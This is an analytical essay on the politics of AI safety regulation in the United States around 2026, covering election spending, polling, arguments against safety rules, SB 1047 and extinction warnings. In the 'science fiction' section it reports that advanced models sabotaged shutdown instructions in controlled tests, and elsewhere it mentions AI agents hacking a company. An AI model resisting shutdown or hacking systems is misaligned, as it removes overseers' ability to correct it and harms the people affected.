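Most of the AI money in the congressional elections came from rival super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single set of federal rules that would override state laws. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which had significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry.

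Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that pro-safety committees spent $44.4 million and committees opposing strict rules spent $27.9 million. Together that is about 2% of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

Much of the money went to a single Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, was running for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two big networks spent $21.3 million on that race, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. Bores lost, even though Public First, which backed him, spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, which opposed him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither side could claim the result showed whether voters supported safety rules.

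After the primaries, the networks grew cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Advertisements on both sides focused more on data centers and political enemies than on how to regulate AI models. In Kansas, the industry-friendly Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit", according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers". Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races aired advertisements against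 technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted by Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*.

Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general election races it entered, by Gage's count. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. But nine of the ten were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so his party's gains don't explain his defeat.

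Public First backed candidates of both parties, so its results help show how much the wave mattered. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, but the Republicans mostly lost. If support for AI safety had decided these races, those Republicans should have done better.

Opposing data centers may have helped some Democrats. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line against data centers. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium and beat Governor Greg Abbott, who had also ordered a halt to data center permits in September. But most Republican voters who opposed a local data center still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Ohio's Senate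 race shows how hard it is to isolate one cause. Brown won on a night when his party did well almost everywhere, after the cryptocurrency industry had spent more than $64 million against him.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That is reasonable, since other issues ranked well ahead of AI in the exit polls, the AI committees spent little in close races, and party explains most of the committees' wins and losses.

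### Low priority and blocked majorities

Opposition to data centers is the clearest evidence against the claim that Americans worry about AI but do nothing. Residents collected signatures, removed local officials and won almost every vote. Abbott and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser quoted by Mills, took the shift as a sign of public pressure, though he hadn't seen either governor's private polling.

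The claim is much better supported for rules on AI models. Support for such rules is broad, but few people rank AI as their top issue, and there is no clear case of a member of Congress losing a seat for opposing safety tests. The data center campaigns won't necessarily add to the pressure for testing, because a legislator can satisfy most of the voters behind them with a moratorium or a cap on electricity rates, without addressing testing.

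The claim that lawmakers block what the public wants is also partly true. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 even though it had a large lead in the fairest poll, and in early December 2026 the three federal bills on advanced models were still waiting in Congress. But California has since passed weaker rules on safety plans and incident reports, and a framework for audits, so the claim fits the strictest proposals better than safety measures in general. Part of the reason is probably that voters give the issue low priority, so a governor risks little by vetoing a bill that few of them are following.

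A better test may come in the first months of 2027, when Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill with tough safety standards and mandatory testing, though President Trump would still have to sign it. If Congress passes it, a change in public support would not explain it well, since support was already high and rose only slightly in 2026. The growing priority of AI and the new Democratic majorities, which voters elected mainly for other reasons, would explain it better.

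## The arguments made against safety rules

Most opponents of AI safety rules say they favor safety, as the business associations did in their letters on SB 1047. The economist Albert Hirschman (1988) found the same pattern in arguments against earlier reforms in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*. When a reform's goal is popular, its opponents gain little by attacking that goal. They endorse it, "sincerely or otherwise", and argue that the reform is a bad way to reach it.

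### Hirschman's three arguments

Hirschman looked at the reactions against the French Revolution's declaration of rights, the extension of the vote and the welfare state. Three arguments kept coming up:

- Perversity: the reform will backfire and produce the opposite of what its supporters want. Critics of England's Poor Laws said that relief for the poor encouraged idleness and so created more poverty.
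- Futility: the reform will change nothing that matters, because the forces behind the problem are too strong for it.
- Jeopardy: the reform may work, but it will endanger something valuable that people already have, such as individual liberty.

A reform can't both make a problem worse and leave it unchanged, so perversity and futility usually come from different critics.

An argument that takes one of these forms may still be correct. Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, but thought this happened much less often than critics claimed. More commonly, a side effect cancels part of the benefit. Seat belts may make some drivers careless, but they are unlikely to cause more deaths than they prevent. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) similarly concluded that in more recent debates, evidence sometimes supports the three arguments, but they are often speculation.

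Reformers use these arguments too. A campaigner makes a perversity argument, for example, by saying that a weak federal AI law would leave people less safe because it would override stronger state laws. In a later essay for The American Prospect, Hirschman told reformers to take the three arguments seriously because a proposal's opponents are good at spotting its real dangers.

### Rules cost innovation and jobs

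One argument against safety rules, a jeopardy argument in Hirschman's terms, is that AI is already doing a lot of good, that rules will delay or prevent some of it, and that the loss will outweigh any harm the rules avert. According to the AI Policy Institute, the benefits skeptics have in mind are faster drug discovery, wider access to legal and medical expertise, and small businesses that can operate on a scale once reserved for large firms. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that SB 1047 would threaten new developers with "severe penalties and enforcement actions while demanding substantial upfront investment".

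Supporters of AI rules can reply that a narrow rule adds little to companies' existing spending and legal duties. A company that can spend $100 million on training a model can afford an auditor. Brookings points out that American liability law already expected AI developers to take reasonable care. SB 1047 largely spelled out what this meant for the most expensive models. This is a better reply than the one supporters sometimes give, that safety and innovation never conflict. Hirschman advised reformers against this kind of claim, because people who won't admit that a reform has drawbacks are badly prepared to argue about how large they are.

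The reply is less convincing for stricter measures. If a government review delays a model by six months, everyone who would have benefited from it has to wait, and a halt to development would deprive people of far more. The argument about innovation is therefore strong against a long pause, even though it is weak against incident reporting.

In a June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about some rules after presenting, for each rule, the supporters' case and then the critics'.

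| Proposal | What critics said | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | Costly compliance, slower development | 70% | 14% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Costly legal disputes, leaked company secrets | 69% | 14% |
| Formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control | 65% | 19% |
| Export controls on AI | Less competitive US companies, foreign rivals building their own AI | 64% | 16% |
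| Government testing for national security risks | Too much government influence, slower American AI | 59% | 23% |
| Shared international safety standards | Foreign influence, slower progress while China continues without restrictions | 55% | 26% |

All six proposals kept majority support, but the survey does not show how many people the objections swayed, because the institute did not ask a comparison group the same questions without the objections. As in the institute's July 2024 poll on SB 1047, some questions also set vivid dangers against abstract objections.

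Some pollsters make the choice much too easy. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), from the advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports a May 2025 survey it ran with the polling firm Echelon Insights. In that survey, 86% of voters preferred an approach focused on protecting children online, while 7% preferred one that generally avoided regulation for the sake of growth and innovation. Few people will tell a pollster that they put growth ahead of children, so the result is weak evidence of how voters view audits or safety tests.

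The claim about jobs is probably less persuasive than the claim about innovation. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, so many will hear "this rule will slow AI down" as good news for their own jobs. The argument makes more sense in California, where many people work for technology companies or depend on the taxes those companies pay.

### Rules entrench large companies and harm open models

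One argument is that rules meant to restrain powerful companies end up protecting them. Complying with a law costs about the same for a company with 50 employees as for one with 50,000, so the burden is heavier on small firms. Developers who publish open-source models can't recall or control the copies, and they may stop publishing if the law holds them responsible for what strangers do with those copies. The startups and academics who build on open models would then depend on a few large companies.

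Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford University, argued that SB 1047 would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs" by making them "predict every possible use of their model", and that its shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI.

Much of this objection doesn't apply to SB 1047, whose spending threshold exempted nearly all startups and academics. If anything, a rule that applies only to the largest companies gives their small competitors an advantage.

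The threshold doesn't help a small company that builds on a large company's open model, because the large company may decide that publishing the model is too risky. Brookings concedes that SB 1047 would have made open release harder if a jury found it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions. A jury might well have found that, since a determined person could at the time strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Brookings adds that existing liability law might have led to the same verdict without the bill.

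Better drafting of the rules can't remove the disagreement about open models. People can study, adapt and run an open model without anyone's permission, which also means that nobody can withdraw it if it proves dangerous. People who think that near-future models could help to make a biological weapon will accept fewer open models for the sake of safety, while those who think the danger is remote, and worry more about a few companies controlling the technology, will not.

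In their joint poll on SB 1047, the AI Policy Institute and Dean Ball presented this argument as the opponents' main point, and the bill still led by 37 points. Resentment of large technology companies is easier to use for regulation than against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, defended state AI laws in 2025 by arguing that suspending them could let "Big Tech" go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Some people also direct this resentment at AI companies that ask for rules, because they suspect the companies want to shut out competitors.

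### China will not stop

In September 2026, President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China in AI and should stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He was visiting Ireland, and had been asked about a statement the day before by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump also said that winning would help to deal with the technology's risks.

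The argument about competition with China combines futility with jeopardy. If China builds dangerous AI anyway, American rules won't keep the world safe, and the United States may also lose its lead because of them. This is a good reason to reject a rule only if the rule would slow American companies enough to matter, China is unwilling to accept similar limits, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger the rule would reduce.

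Safety rules differ in how much they slow companies down. Reporting an accident takes a company's lawyers a few days, whereas a pause could delay development by months. Some safety measures even protect the American lead. SB 1047 would have required companies to guard their models against theft, and a country that steals a model doesn't have to spend years catching up.

Whether China would accept limits depends partly on what the United States offers in return. Before President Xi Jinping's visit in late September, Trump expected no moves toward guardrails at their summit. He wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and said that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). If he described China's position accurately, that supports the argument that China won't stop. But the United States wasn't asking China to stop, so the summit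 did not test what China would agree to if the United States offered something in return.

The best reply to the argument about competition with China is that building a very powerful AI system first does not protect Americans if nobody can control it. This reply persuades only people who take that danger seriously. Someone who mainly fears Chinese cyberattacks or weapons has good reason to care who is ahead.

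Most Americans see some value in leading the world in AI, but fewer than half consider it a high priority. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults. It found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too important or not important at all. Only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead. The argument that the United States must keep its lead may puzzle people who think China is already ahead.

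Pew also found that leading mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats (54% to 34%) and more to people 65 and over than to those under 30 (56% to 26%). In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. The voters who care most about beating China are therefore often the ones who worry most about AI, which makes the argument harder to use.

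*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority wanted stricter AI rules even if the rules might give China the lead. Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats and independents, but more of them favored the rules than opposed them. A year earlier, the firm found that most voters preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. In the same survey, majorities wanted to keep America's lead and to slow China's development of AI. So voters also care about the competition, and they may hope that the country won't have to choose between stricter rules and its lead.

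*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a March survey that supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. It compared the popularity of guardrails with the share of people who thought it important to lead China, but didn't ask people to give up one for the other. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members may lose work to AI, commissioned the survey.

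An older experiment, published in 2019 as *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested the arguments themselves. The Centre for the Governance of AI told all respondents that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a national security official who wanted the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that the race would lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then rated two policies: investing more in military AI, and cooperating with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

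The official's call to stay ahead changed little. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but the one quoting Hawking, which gave much the same warning, had no clear effect. These results are weak evidence that warnings about an arms race work. Musk may have been a more persuasive messenger, or the one large effect among several comparisons may have been due to chance. The researchers also found almost no correlation (−0.05) between people's views on the two policies, and many respondents supported both.

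The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests that the argument about China may work best against international standards. The question on those standards was the only one of the six to mention China continuing without restrictions, and it had the lowest support and the highest opposition. Republicans supported the standards by 49% to 33%. The question also included critics' warnings about foreign governments gaining influence over American companies, so China may not explain the result. But it makes sense that fear of a rival would reduce support for an agreement with other countries more than for a domestic testing rule.

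### State rules make an unworkable patchwork

One argument is that Congress should set a single standard for AI and stop the states from adding to it. A company offers the same AI model in every state, so 50 sets of rules could mean 50 sets of tests and reports. On this view, the strictest large state would in effect decide policy for the whole country, although voters elsewhere have no say in its legislature.

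Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, combined the objection to conflicting state rules with the argument about China. StateScoop quoted him as saying that the United States should use its talent, data and innovation, and "not shackle its AI companies with a patchwork of conflicting state regulations". In the R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from 'Big, Beautiful Bill' in 99-1 Senate vote*, Adam Thierer of the institute, which generally favors free markets, counted more than 1,000 "AI-related laws" across the country.

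Thierer's count of laws doesn't show that they conflict. A company can easily obey one state's law on faked videos and another's on self-driving cars. Rules for the largest models, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a 2026 Illinois bill, make up a small part of his total. These rules could still become a burden if more states pass them and each requires a different report on the same model.

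The strongest reply is that Congress has had years to set a national standard and hasn't. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Blackburn told the Senate in July 2025, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," and then pointed out that the states had acted. Removing state laws before Congress agreed on a standard would leave no rules in the meantime. Congress could also set a minimum standard and let states go further, though companies would still face different rules in different states.

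Blackburn was speaking about a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The House had passed it in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill, and the final version would have denied states with such rules a share of $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Blackburn had negotiated a softer version with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the measure's main backer, but abandoned it within a day. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

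The 99-1 vote makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Cruz also voted to remove the moratorium after the compromise collapsed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes Maria Cantwell, a Democratic sponsor of the amendment, who defended state consumer protection laws but also looked forward to a new federal framework. Senators who wanted an eventual federal standard could vote with those who wanted states to have final authority.

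By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language in another attempt to preempt state AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous". In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law could override a state law like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission had the power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

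The proposals in Congress became narrower. The Great American AI Act proposed a three-year freeze. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor, published a revised outline calling for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast notes that it is unclear who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

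Polls show little support for barring states from regulating AI. In the Common Sense Media poll, 59% of voters opposed putting the ten-year moratorium in the budget bill, and Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. In the AI Policy Institute's survey a year later, only 16% of respondents and 20% of Republicans would bar state regulation.

The institute adds the 50% who would let states regulate until Congress passes a law to the 20% who would simply let them set their own rules, and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could add the same 50% to the 16% and conclude that two-thirds would accept federal rules alone once Congress has passed some. Respondents weren't told how strong the federal law would be or whether stricter state laws could survive it, so the results don't show which reading is right. They do suggest that the patchwork argument is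 unpopular when used to oppose all rules but could be quite persuasive when used to support a single set.

### The dangers are science fiction

On September 14, 2026, Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax, writing, "I am the Hoax Buster." RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he compared these fears to warnings about climate change. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he also said he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and blamed efforts to limit the technology on a conspiracy.

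Critics who make the argument more carefully say that AI has never taken over anything, that forecasts of human extinction are guesses, and that governments shouldn't burden a useful industry because of them. Other critics accept that AI does harm but think that talk of extinction distracts from the harms people already suffer.

This argument denies the problem instead of criticizing the remedy, so it does not fit Hirschman's scheme. Hirschman expected opponents to avoid denying a problem that the public cared about, and Trump soon moved closer to that pattern. By November, Trump was saying that the risks were manageable and was open to guardrails, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

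Supporters of safety rules can reply that the case for most of the rules doesn't depend on a robot takeover. SB 1047's list of critical harms began with weapons and cyberattacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks are no longer hypothetical. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, to a vetted group of defenders. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) credits that announcement with a remarkable shift among Trump administration officials who had dismissed the national security risks of AI.

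The evidence for loss of control is less direct. In controlled tests, researchers have seen advanced models sabotage instructions to shut down. These results don't show that an AI system could escape human control for good, but they make it harder to call the whole subject fiction. Someone who rejects every forecast of extinction can still want an outsider to check whether a model follows a shutdown command.

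Hirschman would have agreed with part of the skeptics' complaint. In his essay in The American Prospect, he told reformers to stop claiming that disaster will follow if nobody adopts their program. But he was writing about reforms such as foreign aid, which supporters could defend as just without predicting a revolution. Campaigners for rules against catastrophic AI accidents can't leave out the catastrophe, because the rules are meant to prevent it.

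None of the polls tested the hoax argument by showing it to only some respondents. The argument did not end public worry. In the Quinnipiac poll that began ten days after Trump's post, 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In an April 2025 poll by Eichen and colleagues, 53% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats thought that AI would threaten the future of humanity. The argument may have had more effect on Trump's supporters, but the fall in the share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast is only weak evidence of that.

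### Honest objections and false claims about SB 1047

An objection is a prediction or a judgment, such as "this rule will drive developers away." People can dispute it in good faith because nobody knows the future, but anyone can check a statement about what a bill requires against the text. Two days before SB 1047 was vetoed, Brookings compared opponents' statements about the bill with its successive versions and identified four important misrepresentations.

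The first argument was about how sure developers had to be that a model was safe. At the time, the bill asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Opponents said that companies would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech called this "virtually impossible", and they would have been right if the bill had required it.

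The most alarming claim, promoted by the startup investor Y Combinator, was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Developers had to submit their safety plans under penalty of perjury, but perjury in California means willfully stating something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake would not have counted. Prosecutors also rarely bring perjury charges, because intent is hard to prove. Some critics worried, more reasonably, that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision.

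Li's claim that the shutdown requirement would kill open models is harder to judge. When Li made it, legislators had already amended the bill so that the requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control, but another phrase in the same version still applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings calls the case ambiguous, and a careful reader could have reached Li's conclusion. The final amendments removed the conflict.

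The most widespread claim was probably that the bill covered small developers. The bill would have exempted most of the "budding coders" Li referred to and the "new model developers" the Chamber of Progress referred to. Andreessen Horowitz said the bill applied to people who adapted existing models "regardless of training costs". Brookings attributes this claim to a misreading of the bill's definition of a developer.

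Opponents also found real defects in the bill. Under the May 2024 version, a company could keep altering another company's model without ever becoming legally responsible for it, so the original developer might have been held responsible for something it hadn't made. The bill at first defined the models it covered only by computing power, so it would have reached smaller companies as computing became cheaper. Lawmakers then added the cost threshold. "Reasonable assurance" was also a less established legal standard than "reasonable care", which courts have interpreted for centuries. And some critics sincerely thought that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development.

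The false claims probably affected the bill as well. Legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", likely in part because the old standard had been misrepresented. Brookings thinks the change made the legal position clearer and the safety standard less demanding. Legislators also replaced the perjury penalty with ordinary civil liability, which may have made little practical difference.

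But Anthropic openly requested the amendment that weakened the bill most. An earlier version let the attorney general sue over careless safety practices before any harm occurred, while the final version required actual or imminent harm. Supporters who blame the bill's troubles on misinformation alone leave out this ordinary bargaining.

### How an unpopular argument can win

None of the five arguments has turned a majority of Americans against AI safety rules in a fairly worded poll. Opponents do not need a majority, because the existing law stays in place if nothing passes.

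An argument can succeed by creating doubt. Legislators could have changed the perjury clause just because they thought the question of engineers going to prison would keep coming up, even if they didn't believe it would happen. Hirschman argued similarly that in economic policy, the mere possibility that a measure will backfire gives its critics a powerful debating point. A bill's author needs a paragraph on perjury law to answer a critic's one-sentence claim that the bill will jail programmers.

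An argument can also divide people who want the same thing. People who would all have voted for mandatory audits spent the summer arguing over whether the Great American AI Act should preempt state laws. Bullock called the act the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of advanced AI, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trahan, who helped write the draft, also wanted strong rules.

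Trahan's proposal for floor preemption may bring them back together, but it gives companies worried about a patchwork of state rules less reason to support the bill. Its main appeal to them was a single national standard, and floor preemption would leave stricter state rules in force.

Finally, officials can use an argument as a respectable reason for a decision. Governor Newsom explained his veto of SB 1047 by objecting to the bill's criteria for which systems to regulate, and the veto could stand whether or not voters were convinced. In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new law dropped many important requirements for safety and testing. Lawmakers may have had their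 own doubts about the old law, but its opponents got much of what they wanted without winning in court or at the polls.

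## Warnings of human extinction

Before 2023, most people who feared that AI could wipe out humanity made little effort to warn the public. Some have since published warnings in open letters, a magazine article and a book. Advocates disagree about whether these warnings win support for safety measures or put people off.

### From private worry to public warning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that turned to the dangers of smarter-than-human AI in about 2003. For most of the next two decades it did research and spoke mainly to people with the technical skills to help. Other people worried about AI took jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, where they could argue for caution from within. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) calls this an "inside game".

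One reason to avoid a mass audience was the fear of looking foolish. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats the difficulty of talking about existential risk as itself a danger. It cites an argument that climate scientists understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. It also quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought films about the end of the world made it harder to persuade the public that real catastrophes could happen.

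Participants in a 2023 online discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, gave other reasons. The field was tiny, and voters cared far more about the economy and health care. A researcher at an AI company had expected the quality of debate to fall once the subject became popular. Some people had expected AI to overtake humans suddenly, which would have left little time for public opinion to matter. One organizer wrote that the field's thinkers had so little faith in public debate that they sometimes discouraged others from trying to reach a wide audience.

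ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought AI to wide public attention, and five prominent warnings followed over the next three years. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in TIME that a pause was not enough. The Center for AI Safety then released a one-sentence statement. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence.

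| Warning | Date | Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | AI companies, and governments if the companies refused | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| Yudkowsky's TIME article | March 2023 | Governments | An indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, backed by an enforceable international agreement |
| Center for AI Safety statement | May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" |
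| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | September 2025 | Governments, and readers as citizens | An international halt, with monitoring of the computers that could train more powerful AI |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence | October 2025 | Nobody in particular, though only governments could enforce it | A ban until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |

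The pause letter warned of propaganda and job loss as well as extinction. No leading company paused, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. That statement ranked extinction from AI alongside "pandemics and nuclear war", but it was easier to sign because it didn't commit anyone to a particular rule. The requests made in 2025 were much more specific. The bill Senator Sanders unveiled in September 2026 goes further still, because it would ban superintelligence permanently.

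MIRI changed course in 2023 partly because people were more receptive to the warnings than it had expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened a Senate forum that year by asking everyone present for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI would lead to a doomsday scenario.

### The case for a blunt warning

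In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI set out to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It chose to talk about extinction bluntly, against advice to be more diplomatic.

MIRI's staff believe that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone if companies build it before they know how to control it, so they consider milder warnings less than honest. They also think audiences notice when a speaker is holding back. By their account, many people at organizations with more cautious messaging agree with them in private but soften their warnings in public.

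Extinction may also be the only danger large enough to justify the worldwide halt that MIRI wants. A halt would delay new medicines and cost companies fortunes. If the worst AI could do were to enable fraud or put people out of work, better policing or retraining would make more sense.

MIRI expects softer language to lead to weaker laws, because legislators make compromises. A legislator who thinks of AI as an ordinary industry may trade away a safety requirement for something else she wants. MIRI thinks legislators will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that otherwise everyone will die, including their own children.

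Soares applied this argument to SB 1047 in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He had advised the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, one of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that it had been too timid. In his view, politicians took it for an attempt to protect large companies from competition, and its mildness made the warning behind it look suspicious, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. He concedes that the same events fit both views.

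Soares understates what SB 1047 required, which included outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. But polls on the bill lend his argument some support. The bill had majority support in every poll that mentioned catastrophic dangers, but not in the one that left them out. Those dangers were mostly weapons and cyberattacks, so the polls are evidence that mentioning a catastrophe raises support, but they don't show how a prediction of extinction would have affected it.

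Soares's other evidence is the praise his book received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals; five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Most elected officials declined to comment, including some who praised the book in private. The response from security experts is impressive, but the officials' silence suggests that politicians still expected endorsing such a blunt message to hurt them.

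Making people worry about AI is not enough to win their support for a halt to its development. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, only 21% of likely voters chose a ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was required safety measures. To win over the rest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would have to convince them that safety measures can't prevent the catastrophe it warns of. That claim is harder to defend than the claim that AI is dangerous, and many advocates of audits and testing reject it.

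MIRI also makes the more modest request that governments and AI companies prepare an "off switch", meaning the laws, agreements and technical controls they would need to halt dangerous development if they later decided to. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely could support this as a precaution, so support for it depends much less on a blunt warning.

### Disbelief, avoidance and nothing to do

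Many people who reject a warning of extinction don't reject safety measures. In 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement on extinction risk from AI and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers and reported the objections in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

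Among the 31% of the new sample who disagreed, 36% thought other problems, often climate change, were more important, while 23% denied that AI would cause extinction and 22% thought it was not a threat yet. Only 3% dismissed the danger as science fiction. Some people gave more than one reason.

Many of them objected mainly to the comparison with other disasters. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Another did not believe that AI could cause extinction but thought people should monitor it carefully to prevent bad effects. Either respondent could favor audits. Rethink Priorities raised this possibility without testing it, but in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% supported the standards without that concern.

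The answers also date from 2023. One respondent felt safe because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably transcribe a text message. Fewer people would find such failures reassuring after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked another company.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the subject of extinction itself drives people away. According to terror management theory, a body of psychological research, reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. People also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of sudden leaps in AI feel unreal, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that safety campaigners are unusually able to think about extinction and still act, which would make them poor judges of how other people will respond.

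Few people searched online for "AI extinction" even after the warnings of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides involving chatbots. This shows that the warnings didn't make many people curious. It is weaker evidence about their opinions, since people can support a rule without looking it up.

The 1983 film *The Day After*, about a nuclear war, counts against the claim about death, because Trippenbach and colleagues themselves say it changed public opinion. They reply that viewers had already seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If this explains the film's effect, people can face the thought of mass death when the danger is familiar, and the problem with AI takeover may be that it is abstract.

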